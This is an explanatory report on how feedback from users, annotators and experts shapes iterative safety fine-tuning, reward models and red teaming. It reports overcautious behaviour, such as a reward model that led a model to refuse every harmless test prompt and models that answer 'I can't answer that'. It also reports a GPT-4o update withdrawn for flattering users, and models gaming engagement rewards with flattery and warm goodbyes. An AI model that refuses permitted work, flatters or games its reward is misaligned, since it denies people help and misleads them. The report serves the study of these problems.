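# How feedback from users, annotators and experts shapes successive rounds of AI safety training and red teaming

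## The feedback loop and the training methods it uses

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting one word after another, which it learns to do from an enormous body of text. Developers keep training the model long after they release it. They collect users' reactions to its answers, pay people to compare and correct answers, ask specialists about answers that need special knowledge, and have people or programs attack the model. They then retrain it on this material, test the new version and decide whether to replace the old one. One pass through these steps is a round. Safety fine-tuning is the part of the retraining that changes how the model responds where harm is possible, for instance when someone asks about weapons, suicide or medicines. Rounds can follow one another quickly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released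 five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in that model's first year.

### One fault, one round

Suppose a woman with a cold asks a chatbot how much paracetamol she may take and mentions that she is also using a cold remedy. The chatbot gives her the usual daily maximum but does not warn her that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol. Later she sees paracetamol listed on the remedy's box, presses thumbs-down in the chat and types a sentence about what went wrong.

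A written comment is more useful to the developer than a thumbs-down, which shows only that someone disliked something. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for companies that build products on Meta's Llama models, recommends offering both, because free text can reveal problems that nobody foresaw.

A large product generates far more conversations than anyone can read, so developers first have to select a sample. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of that step. It describes how Meta took the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Meta's goal was to make the characters more engaging, with safety as a condition of release, but safety training uses the same process. Software removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, discards near-duplicates, and balances the rest so that, for example,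 no single character supplies more than 3% of the sample. The safety filter may well throw out some of the conversations in which a model behaved worst. Meta could also find such behavior through staff and contractors, who talked to each new version and gave feedback aimed at particular faults, including safety faults.

If the paracetamol conversation gets through, it reaches an annotator, someone the developer pays to label responses according to written instructions. Annotators in Meta's system answered set questions about a response, ranked two alternatives, or rewrote a poor one. Few annotators can judge a drug dose, so a careful developer would pass this case to a pharmacist or a doctor. The review might produce a corrected answer that warns about the double dose and a record that this answer is better than the original. The developer adds both to many thousands of other pieces of training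 data and trains a new version.

OpenAI then tests a candidate model on fixed sets of questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and runs safety tests that can block a release. For its most advanced models and risky new products, it also commissions red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the fault. A candidate that passes goes into an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model while others keep the old one. Nie and colleagues typically gave each group 10% of the traffic and compared what the users did over a week. A release gate is any condition that a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. Meta's gate included automated safety checks and a red-team review. Gates sometimes miss problems, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users.

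One corrected example among thousands may change very little, so the next person with a cold may not get a better answer. The developer will only find out if the tests also include questions of this kind.

### Who sees what

Users know what they wanted and what happened afterwards. The woman in the example had the box in her hand, and no annotator or doctor who read the conversation later could have known which remedy she had bought. Users also find uses for a model that nobody planned. But they can judge an answer only by what they know. If she had not read the box, she might have pressed thumbs-up for the same dangerous answer.

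Annotators see two responses side by side and judge them against a written standard. They also read many conversations, so they can spot things that one user would miss. Nie and colleagues always asked their annotators whether a response was "templated", meaning that it repeated a phrase found across many responses or conversations. Annotators' weak point is checking facts. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) told their annotators that lying is not helpful. The annotators still often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, even though they could have checked the addresses by clicking on them.

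Domain experts, such as clinicians, lawyers or security specialists, can recognise when an answer reads well but is wrong, and can say what a good answer must contain. Meta's guide therefore recommends that they judge responses in the risk categories they know. But there are few such experts, and they see only the cases someone sends them.

Red teamers can come from any of these groups, but they have a different task. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, describes red teaming by more than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Some were specialists in fields such as election fraud, law and cybersecurity. Meta's ordinary safety annotators also attacked the model, since their job began with writing a prompt they thought would draw an unsafe response.

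### How labels change a model

The corrected paracetamol answer goes into supervised fine-tuning. The developer gives the model prompts paired with good answers and adjusts its internal numbers to make it more likely to produce those answers, word by word. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step when training its InstructGPT models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Meta's *Llama 2* team stopped at 27,540 examples. When the team checked 180 of them, the model's own answers were often as good as those the annotators had written. The team concluded that annotators' time was better spent comparing answers than writing them. Annotators vary in writing skill, and a model that imitates them learns from their poor answers as well as their good ones. They are arguably more consistent when they only have to choose between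 answers.

Choosing between two answers produces a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, received responses from two variants of the model, picked one, and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale. For safety, they picked the response that was safer under a set of guidelines. Meta collected more than a million pairs this way.

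No team could label every response that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for the annotators. This reward model commonly starts as a copy of the language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number, the score *r* of a response. To connect scores with human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952:

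P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about a 73% chance that a person will pick A. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 give the same result, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training works in the other direction, from known choices to scores. For each pair, the developer computes a penalty, −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the reward model to reduce it. With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so a label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that confirms them. Bai and colleagues compared the resulting percentages with human choices held out of training. The percentages from a reward model trained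 only on helpfulness data matched those choices very well, while those from a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

A single score per response can't capture differences between people's preferences. If 27 people in 100 prefer B, a model trained towards the highest score will still tend to give them A. The scores also reflect only the preferences of the people the developer hired. Ouyang and colleagues, who used about 40 contractors, wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

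With a reward model in hand, the developer can turn to reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

total reward = r − λ × D

Here D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets how much weight that movement gets. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001 and suspected that the divergence term was unnecessary. In commercial products, the reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI uses signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response, among others, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour.

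Rejection sampling is a simpler use of the same scores. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and the developer uses the highest-scoring one as an example for fine-tuning, as if a person had written it. Meta used only this method for the earlier versions of Llama 2 and later added reinforcement learning on top of it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises it as refining the language model through a loss that comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Instead of a reward model's score, DPO uses the change in a response's probability relative to the starting model, and training widens the gap between the chosen response and the rejected one. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback is unstable and needs a lot of tuning,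 and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) opts for direct preference learning because it is stable and efficient. Nie and colleagues used DPO as a "small patch" for urgent safety and style fixes, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer who thought a fault like the paracetamol answer was urgent could address it at that stage.

### Why developers repeat the round

A reward model becomes unreliable as training improves the language model's responses, because it learned from an older model's responses, most of which were mediocre by comparison. Meta's *Llama 2* team therefore gathered new comparisons on the latest model before each round of tuning, collecting labels in weekly batches.

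Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh labels help by training two models on equal amounts of data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the earliest model, and the other was an even mixture from three successive stages of the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that repeating the round improves helpfulness. The comparisons Anthropic gathered from its weekly refreshed models contained no red-team data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same schedule makes a model safer.

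Repeated rounds of training can also undo earlier gains. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 only on responses sampled from the second, and found that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta reported that this solved the problem but published no figures.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

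Developers need numbers to compare one round with the next. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that draw an unsafe response. For example, 10 unsafe responses to 200 adversarial prompts give a rate of 5%. *Llama 2* uses a similar measure, the violation percentage. Three annotators rated each response to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and a response counted as a violation if a majority rated it unsafe (1 or 2).

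Over-refusal, which Meta calls false refusal, means declining a harmless request. Meta measured it on ordinary prompts and on 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The rate was about 0.05% on ordinary prompts and much higher on the borderline ones, and it rose on both sets as the team added safety data.

Attack success rate and over-refusal rate are each misleading alone, because a useless or dangerous model can score perfectly on one of them. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model that complies with every request never over-refuses, but it also gives attackers any harmful content they ask for.

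Training can drift towards answers that are harmless but unhelpful. Bai and colleagues observed that "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on red-team prompts, and that a model learns this more easily than it learns to be helpful. Some of their early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. In Meta's tests, the Falcon model and a mid-sized Llama 2 had similar violation percentages (3.88 and 4.45), but Falcon's was low partly because its answers were only a sentence or two long, which left little room for harmful or helpful content.

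It is less clear whether developers can escape the trade-off. Meta's guide calls this "probably impossible", since any system that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable will make mistakes in both directions. In the guide's example, a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme works may be a swindler or a potential victim. Yet when Meta's team increased the safety data for Llama 2 from none to the full amount, about 100,000 examples, the average helpfulness score stayed level. The model did worse on borderline prompts, which a developer tracking only the average would have missed.

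### Where the loop came from

Alternating between attack and repair predates current chatbots. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) adapted a "build it, break it, fix it" contest from software security to conversation. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, and the researchers retrained the classifier on 1,000 such messages per round. Over three rounds the attackers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 2.56 and then to 1.6, and they had to switch from swear words to negation and figures of speech. The retraining protected against the kind of attack it was based on, but the score rose to 2.89 when attackers could reply within a conversation, where an innocent sentence can become an insult. Retraining also lowered the classifier's accuracy score for offensive messages from 83.3 to 78.0 on the Wikipedia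 comments it had first learned from.

OpenAI also drew on experience with paying customers. It wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but also encountered spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited output length to curb disinformation, but this had little effect on violations, and existing benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice. OpenAI has a commercial reason to find deployment instructive, but its examples are specific enough to count as evidence.

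In the same month, Ouyang and colleagues described a sequence of training on demonstrations, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. They noted that developers could repeat the last two steps continuously, though the team had mostly not done so itself. Anthropic's weekly updates followed a month later, and Llama 2 went through five successive versions in 2023. In 2024, Microsoft organised the safety training of its Phi-3 models as a cycle of breaking the models and fixing them.

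The role of ordinary users has changed most since then. Meta kept its users' data out of the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2. But for the characters that Nie and colleagues describe, it drew on real conversations for each new version after launch. To help choose among those conversations, it used models that predict whether a user will press thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes.

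## How users' reactions are collected and turned into training data

A user signal is anything a user does that a developer treats as a judgement of a response. Users give explicit signals deliberately, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, adding an emoji, writing a comment, reporting abuse or picking one of two answers shown side by side. Implicit signals come from ordinary behaviour, such as writing back, asking for a new answer, rephrasing the question or leaving, and the developer has to guess why the user did it.

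| Signal | What it can reveal about safety | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Something went wrong, perhaps a harmful answer | The reason, which may be anger at a justified refusal |
| Thumbs-up or heart | The user welcomed the answer, so a refusal might have been needless | Harm that the user wanted or did not notice |
| Written comment | The fault itself, including one nobody foresaw | Faults the user cannot recognise |
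| Abuse report | Content that someone considered harmful | Harmful content that the user asked for |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user prefers | Whether both answers are unsafe |
| Writing back | Very little on its own | Whether the user is satisfied, confused or unhealthily attached |
| Regenerating or rephrasing | The first answer failed, or the user is looking for a way round a refusal | Which of those two it was |
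| Leaving | Very little on its own | Whether the user was satisfied, bored or upset |

All of these signals depend on what the user wanted as well as what the user knew. Someone who asks for help stalking a former partner and gets a workable plan may well press thumbs-up, and a developer who looks for safety problems only among complaints would then miss that conversation.

Users seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so a model trained to predict hearts can undervalue justified refusals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained such a model on responses from Meta's general assistant. They had looked for a signal that was common enough to use, easy to interpret and tied to long-term satisfaction, but none of these criteria concerns safety. Hearts had the strongest tie to long-term satisfaction: when a new user's share of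 hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, against 5% for thumbs-up. The resulting model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and the team found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated.

### From Instagram chats to training examples

Meta set engagement as the goal for its chat characters, and Nie and colleagues measure it in two ways. Breadth is the share of periods within a test week in which the average user was active. Depth is the amount of activity among users who were active at all. Neither measure can guide training directly, because a week's usage totals don't show which response to change. Meta therefore had to turn its traffic into examples and scores.

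Privacy and safety filters run first, using rules and models to find high-risk identifiers so that no information identifying a person reaches the annotators or the training data. A small language model then converts each remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Software groups the texts and discards near-duplicate prompts. This prevents a popular opening line from filling the dataset, but it also removes information about frequency. If a thousand people receive the same dangerous answer, the sample may contain only a few of their conversations.

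Meta applies quotas to the remaining data. Besides the 3% limit on any one character, at least 10% of the sample must be first turns, because Meta considers first impressions critical. The team also balances or monitors language and region, the user's purpose, conversation length, and prompt quality and difficulty. The published list includes no quota for conversations that touch on risk.

Each type of reaction is used to train its own classifier. The classifier reads the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest response, and outputs the probability *p* that the user will react in that way. Meta tried five signals: a reply within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. Training penalizes the classifier by −log *p* when the user reacted that way and −log(1 − *p*) when the user did not. If the classifier gives a thumbs-up a probability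 of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 if the user presses it and 0.22 if not. This method needs only one response per prompt, which is all a normal conversation provides, whereas the preference pairs described earlier need two. Once trained, the classifier can also score responses that no user has seen.

Only the classifiers for replies and thumbs-up proved reliable enough to use, and they help with rejection sampling. For each prompt from recent traffic, software picks a suitable model from a pool that includes larger models Meta does not release to users. The reward model trained on annotators' choices scores that model's responses, and the classifiers' scores also count toward the ranking. If the best response scores below a threshold, the prompt adds nothing to the training data.

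Meta rebuilds this dataset for every new version. Users influence it indirectly. A user's message may serve as a prompt and her thumbs-up may help train a classifier, but the response she approved of need not appear in the training data.

### Four biases in the signals

In a small comparison, the classifiers for replies and thumbs-up largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions of the chat model were better. But Nie and colleagues judged the classifiers unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning because of four biases they had found.

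Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that comes later. A classifier trained on this delayed feedback learns to prefer wordy answers over clarifying questions, which is bad for safety. In the paracetamol example, the best first reply might have been to ask which cold remedy the woman was taking, but few people would have given that question a thumbs-up.

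Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, when the user and the chatbot thank each other and say good night, so the classifier learns to associate approval with pleasantries and flattery. Meta's team considered this the same problem that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

The share of positive reactions also varies by task. Suppose users approve of 90% of responses in romantic role-play and 60% in image generation. A classifier could score every role-play response 0.9 and every image response 0.6 and look quite accurate, but it would be useless for choosing between two role-play responses.

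Finally, earlier turns affect the score. A user who has enjoyed ten exchanges is likely to approve of the eleventh, so the classifiers gave too much weight to the mood of the conversation and too little to the last response.

Reinforcement learning would magnify these biases, pushing the model towards long answers and warm goodbyes whether or not they helped users. Rejection sampling has a more limited effect because it only chooses among a few responses written by existing models. Meta's twelfth version had also failed after training optimized it too hard against a reward model. Meta kept the user signals as additional scores in the ranking, where the biases can still affect which response is chosen, but less strongly. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, did use predicted hearts in reinforcement learning, and found their model signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

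### Where safety comes in

Meta optimised this system for engagement and used users' reactions mainly to make the characters more appealing. For safety, it filtered the data, blocked unsafe prompts and responses during chats, and ran a check before release. It also gave the chat model safety training, but Nie and colleagues list the examples for that training as internal data.

The paper gives no rate of safety violations for any of the 15 versions. Its "instruction violation" rate, which fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions, measures how often a character departed from its description, not harm. The paper does report false refusals, but its text and table give different figures. In the text, false refusals on user traffic start at over 20% and end at under 5%, while in the table they fall from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. Both sets of figures show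 that the model came to refuse harmless requests less often. Without a violation rate, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the model got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones or simply became more permissive.

### Feedback inside the conversation

Users also give feedback on a chatbot's answers in their own messages. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted this feedback into five types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and expressing approval. One of the researchers read 223 English conversations from a public collection and found feedback in 77 of them. Of the 101 instances, 37 were rephrasings and only 9 were approval. Users may express approval less often because it won't get them a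 better answer, whereas a correction might.

Rephrasing is especially useful for training because, if the second answer is better than the first, the two form a preference pair without an annotator. Safety work requires more care, since a user who rewords a request after a refusal may be trying to get around the refusal. The researchers had removed offensive and unsettling conversations before counting, so their figures describe only the milder conversations.

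Finding these remarks automatically was harder. The language model they used flagged 134 passages in the hand-checked sample, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real instances. The researchers argued that many of the false alarms were debatable and ran the method on a million conversations anyway, which produced about 174,000 examples. Models trained on the positive examples beat the same models without this training in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, but the starting models had not had any alignment training, so they were easy to beat.

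Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, went further and built a reward model from conversations alone. They began with 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, another public collection. About 82% carried no explicit judgement of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model then sorted a larger set into five levels of satisfaction. The team dropped the neutral level and kept about 186,000 examples, scored from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Its reward model estimates the probability that a response would score above each level and adds them up:

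R = 1 + P(score > 1) + P(score > 2) + P(score > 3)

A response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gets a score of 2.6. On a test that penalises reward models for being swayed by style, the larger version scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model tested. On a more general benchmark it scored 86.0%, behind the leader's 95.1%. These results suggest that ordinary conversations contain usable information about response quality.

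Training on users' reactions can also make a reward model undervalue correct refusals. Peng and colleagues noticed users complaining when a model had correctly declined a sensitive request, so they had a language model find such cases and correct the labels. It corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. When the team retrained the smaller reward model without those corrections, its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

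Han and colleagues had tried something similar by filtering their heart data with a lightweight safety classifier, but saw only marginal improvement. They left the data largely as it was and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The difference may be that a written complaint usually shows what the user objected to, whereas a missing heart could have many causes. Neither method deals with a harmful answer that the user liked. In WildReward, an interested follow-up question counts as positive engagement, and the correction step covers only negative feedback.

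### Does the feedback improve the next answer?

Researchers disagree about how much developers gain from turning users' reactions into training data. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether using the content of a user's complaint, as well as the fact that the user complained, helps. It helped on short benchmark questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones, and they called the feedback noisy.

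Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation was at fault. They took 500 good answers and had a model make four damaged versions of each, for instance by deleting an essential detail, much like the warning missing from the paracetamol answer. Another model then tried to repair each version, with and without a comment about the fault. A small model fixed 77.9% of the faults with the comment and 42.7% without it, while a larger model fixed 95.6% with it and 86.3% without it. When the larger model fixed a fault only with the comment, an automated judge preferred the repaired version to the one written without the comment just 54.6% of the time, so a developer relying on that judge would discard many real repairs.

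This is good evidence that accurate feedback helps, but weaker evidence about feedback from real users, because the comments came from the same model that had introduced the faults and were based on exact information about them. The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 real conversations, where the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89%, but the automated check of whether a fault had gone agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Before that test, they had to set aside about half of the feedback because it reflected one person's wishes, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, rather than a fault that the developer should correct for everyone.

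### What happens when a model learns every night

Those experiments cover one round, or a few. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models through many. Each model handled 30 tasks a day, a judge decided which attempts had gone well, and that night the system fine-tuned the model on those attempts. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", lasting from six days to a year. All the users were simulated, and the experiments tested competence rather than safety, but they show how misread reactions can affect a model when training repeats.

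Most of the lives took place in a simulated online shop, where models with 0.6 billion parameters were regularly given an exam marked out of 100. Scores for models that learned from the true outcome rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Scores for models that judged their own work reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. In a year-long test, scores for models that judged their own work but also received the user's comments peaked at about 52 on day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

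Kongsilp then handed the decision to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. The first version learned mostly from WildReward's labels, and it treated warm thanks after a failed attempt as full praise. A second version, trained on a wider range of reactions, still made this mistake. When the simulated users became more lifelike, three of its five lives collapsed after the first night, meaning that the model more or less stopped buying anything. Each of the three had learned from one to three polite goodbyes, such as a shopper thanking the assistant for trying and leaving with nothing.

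A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Kongsilp built it after seeing the second version make this mistake and put a nearly identical example in its labelling guide, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but they fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60. Only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for models that saw the true outcome, but Kongsilp could not establish whether having so few caused the decline.

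Across 97 of the two-week lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives a cleaner comparison. Of 20 lives guided by the reaction-reading models, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven had final scores between 0 and 3.

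The result most relevant to safety comes from a customer-service test in which customers could not see whether the agent had changed a booking or an order. The third version interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were still failures. Interpreting reactions better would not have helped, because the customers did not know whether the change had been made. A patient who thanks a chatbot for a plausible but wrong dose can't tell that it is wrong either. Over 30 days, models with 1.7 billion parameters fell from completing 23% of exam tasks to 4%. Models that learned from the true outcome also fell, to 13%, so the misleading thanks can't account for the whole drop.

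### Who reacts, and whose chats count

In Han and colleagues' data, users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. To give the classifier enough positive examples, the team built a training set of a million messages and raised the share of hearts in it to 10%. This doesn't make the people who react any more typical of users. Hearts often came at the end of a chat. They clustered in emotional conversations with the assistant, recommendations and personal writing, so someone asking about a medicine would add little to such a dataset.

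Text feedback comes from more people, and including more users seems to help. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, the reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many users consistently did better. But their data covered only English and Chinese, and the real conversations Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested in 2026 were all in English.

Privacy rules reduce the number of conversations available before this sampling begins. Nie and colleagues explain how Meta removes identifying information, but not what users agreed to or whether they could decline. At other developers too, the terms and account settings determine which conversations can be used, and these can differ between products and change over time. If people who discuss illness, abuse or crime are more likely to keep their chats out of training, developers will have the least feedback on some of the conversations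 where a bad answer does the most harm.

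## Annotators' labels and the reward models built from them

Developers can't rely on users to rate the conversations where a bad answer does the most harm, so they pay annotators to judge some of those conversations against a written standard.

### From instructions to training data

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI collected safety labels for an experiment. The annotators worked from a content policy, which defined unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which set out how the model should respond to each kind of request. Requests for criminal advice called for a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. If someone expressed a wish to die, the model was to give a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's feelings but offers no methods. It was to comply with harmless requests,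 including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text.

Suppose the prompt is a request for malware written in C++. The annotator has a model write four responses and rates each from 1 to 7. In a simplified version of OpenAI's rule, a short apology with a statement of inability gets 7, a refusal loses a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, and disallowed content gets 1. She might give 7 to a plain refusal, 6 to a judgemental one, 5 to one that is both judgemental and rambling, and 1 to working code. If the four responses are too alike, she generates new ones to get a wider range of scores. She also supplies an ideal answer, either by copying a response or by writing her own.

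The four different scores yield six preference pairs for the reward model (7 over 6, 7 over 5 and so on). The prompt and the ideal answer become an example for supervised fine-tuning.

Other teams ask for more than a score. Annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, scored each response, compared those with equal scores, combined the results into a full ranking and highlighted the faulty passages. For *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), 31 annotators compared 60 pairs of rewritten harmful texts. They gave one main reason for each choice and could answer "no clear difference". Without that option, annotators who have no preference must pick a response anyway, and the reward model learns from that choice.

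Choosing between two responses also helps little when both are bad, because the label only shows which is less bad. In that case, Meta's annotators could rewrite a response to give the model an example of a better one. Before training on the choices, Meta filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis. Otherwise the reward model might have learned to score responses by length or emoji count instead of quality.

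### Finished transcripts and live chats

Nie and colleagues describe two kinds of annotation. In static annotation, annotators read a finished conversation, taken from real users or internal testing, and judged only the final response. In interactive annotation, they chatted with a character and judged its responses after every turn.

Static labelling covers what real users ask for and makes it easy for several annotators to judge the same response, but they have to guess what the user wanted. Annotators who chat with the model live know what they wanted and can question a doubtful answer. However, they are paid to play users and may never think of the requests that cause trouble in practice.

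Meta set up a separate live task to check whether characters kept to their descriptions. Annotators saw the character's instructions highlighted on screen, mildly challenged the character, and got two responses at each turn. They tagged any response that broke the description and rewrote one if both did. A developer could use the same format to check whether a model keeps to a safety rule over a long conversation, since it may follow the rule at first and break it later.

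Live choices were harder to predict. By the end of December 2024, the predictions of Meta's newest reward model matched annotators' choices on 74.6% of static pairs and 65.0% of live ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the changing nature of live conversations. Another reason may be that live annotators judge by intentions they never typed, which aren't in the reward model's input.

### What guidelines do

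A reward model learns to favour whatever annotators are told to favour, so editing their guidelines changes the target of the next round. Meta did this after versions 11 and 12 of its characters began to use far too many emojis. It adjusted the guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions. Otherwise, Meta changed its guidelines as little as possible so that labels from different months would stay consistent.

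A small gap in annotators' guidelines can lead a model to refuse harmless prompts. OpenAI's instructions asked annotators to collect varied responses but did not specify how often a refusal should appear among the bad answers to harmless prompts. Only a third of the tasks on harmless prompts included one, and the data had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model then scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The language model trained against it refused every harmless prompt in the test set, although safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. To fix this, the researchers added a refusal as a bad answer to every harmless-prompt task and trained again.

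Annotators fill other gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When ranking responses about self-harm, some of OpenAI's annotators favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues describe auditing a sample of labels each week as one way to keep quality high. A gap that the audits miss may show up only after training, and the developer may have to discard the labels.

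Broad guidelines leave even more to the annotator's judgment. For *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), annotators chose the more harmless of two responses, the one less likely to cause physical, emotional, psychological or social harm to anyone involved. The instructions told them to prefer peaceful and legal solutions, respect for dignity and privacy, constructive advice, and offers of support or professional help, and to avoid stereotypes. An annotator following these instructions has little reason to choose a useful answer over a needless refusal. The researchers used the 1,000 labels only to check automatic methods, but a reward model trained on such labels alone would probably favour refusals.

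Yes-or-no labels have a similar weakness. In a workshop for *Queering the Audits* (2026), four participants examined how annotators label posts "harmful" or "not harmful" to train moderation systems. They said that annotators unfamiliar with queer culture mark content such as drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful, but not the heterosexual equivalent. Four people's views can't show how common this is. Clearer definitions might help, although raters from different demographic groups can disagree even when they follow the same definitions.

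### When three annotators judge the same pair

Nie and colleagues tested how much disagreement between annotators affects reward models. Three annotators independently judged each response pair in a set taken from user traffic. The researchers trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only the unanimous labels, all labels including contradictory ones, or one randomly drawn label per pair. They tested each model against single random labels and against unanimous ones.

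Before this training, a pointwise reward model, which scores one response at a time, matched 59.0% of single labels and 66.8% of unanimous ones. Training barely changed its agreement with single labels (58.9–60.2%) but raised its agreement with unanimous labels by about 4 points, to 70.6–71.0%. A pairwise model, which reads both responses together, gained 1.5–2.4 points on single labels and 5.0–5.8 points on unanimous ones.

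The reward models had improved, but the single-label test was too noisy to show it. Suppose two annotators prefer response A and one prefers B. A randomly drawn label will be B a third of the time, and a reward model that chose A will then count as wrong. If the model sides with the majority on a share *m* of such pairs, its expected score is:

score = (2/3) × m + (1/3) × (1 − m) = 1/3 + m/3

When a reward model goes from siding with the majority of annotators 60% of the time to 70%, its score rises only from 53.3% to 56.7%. Even a model that always sides with the majority scores just 67%. A developer who relied on this test might discard a better reward model.

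However, unanimous pairs are also easier, so 71% overstates how well the model would judge an average pair. In safety work, the pairs annotators disagree on may well involve the borderline requests that most need attention, and a test that excludes those pairs can't show whether the model handles them badly.

The extra labels made little difference for training. The pointwise model trained on one random label per pair matched 71.0% of the unanimous labels, compared with 70.9% for the model trained on unanimous labels alone. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. A developer on a fixed budget could therefore pay for one label per training pair and three per test pair.

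Nie and colleagues caution that their annotators judged how engaging a response was, and that tasks needing factual precision may require stricter agreement. A mistake that most annotators share, such as trusting a confident but wrong drug dose, does not cancel out. Meta did require agreement for one difficult task, deciding when a character should create a picture without being asked.

### Why old labels stop working

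In the autumn of 2024, Meta added a new batch of labels to its reward model's training data roughly every four to six weeks. Nie and colleagues compared how well each version of the model predicted annotators' choices in the newest batch it had trained on and in the next batch, which it had not seen.

| Trained on labels up to | Static, newest batch in training | Static, following batch | Live, newest batch in training | Live, following batch |
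|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
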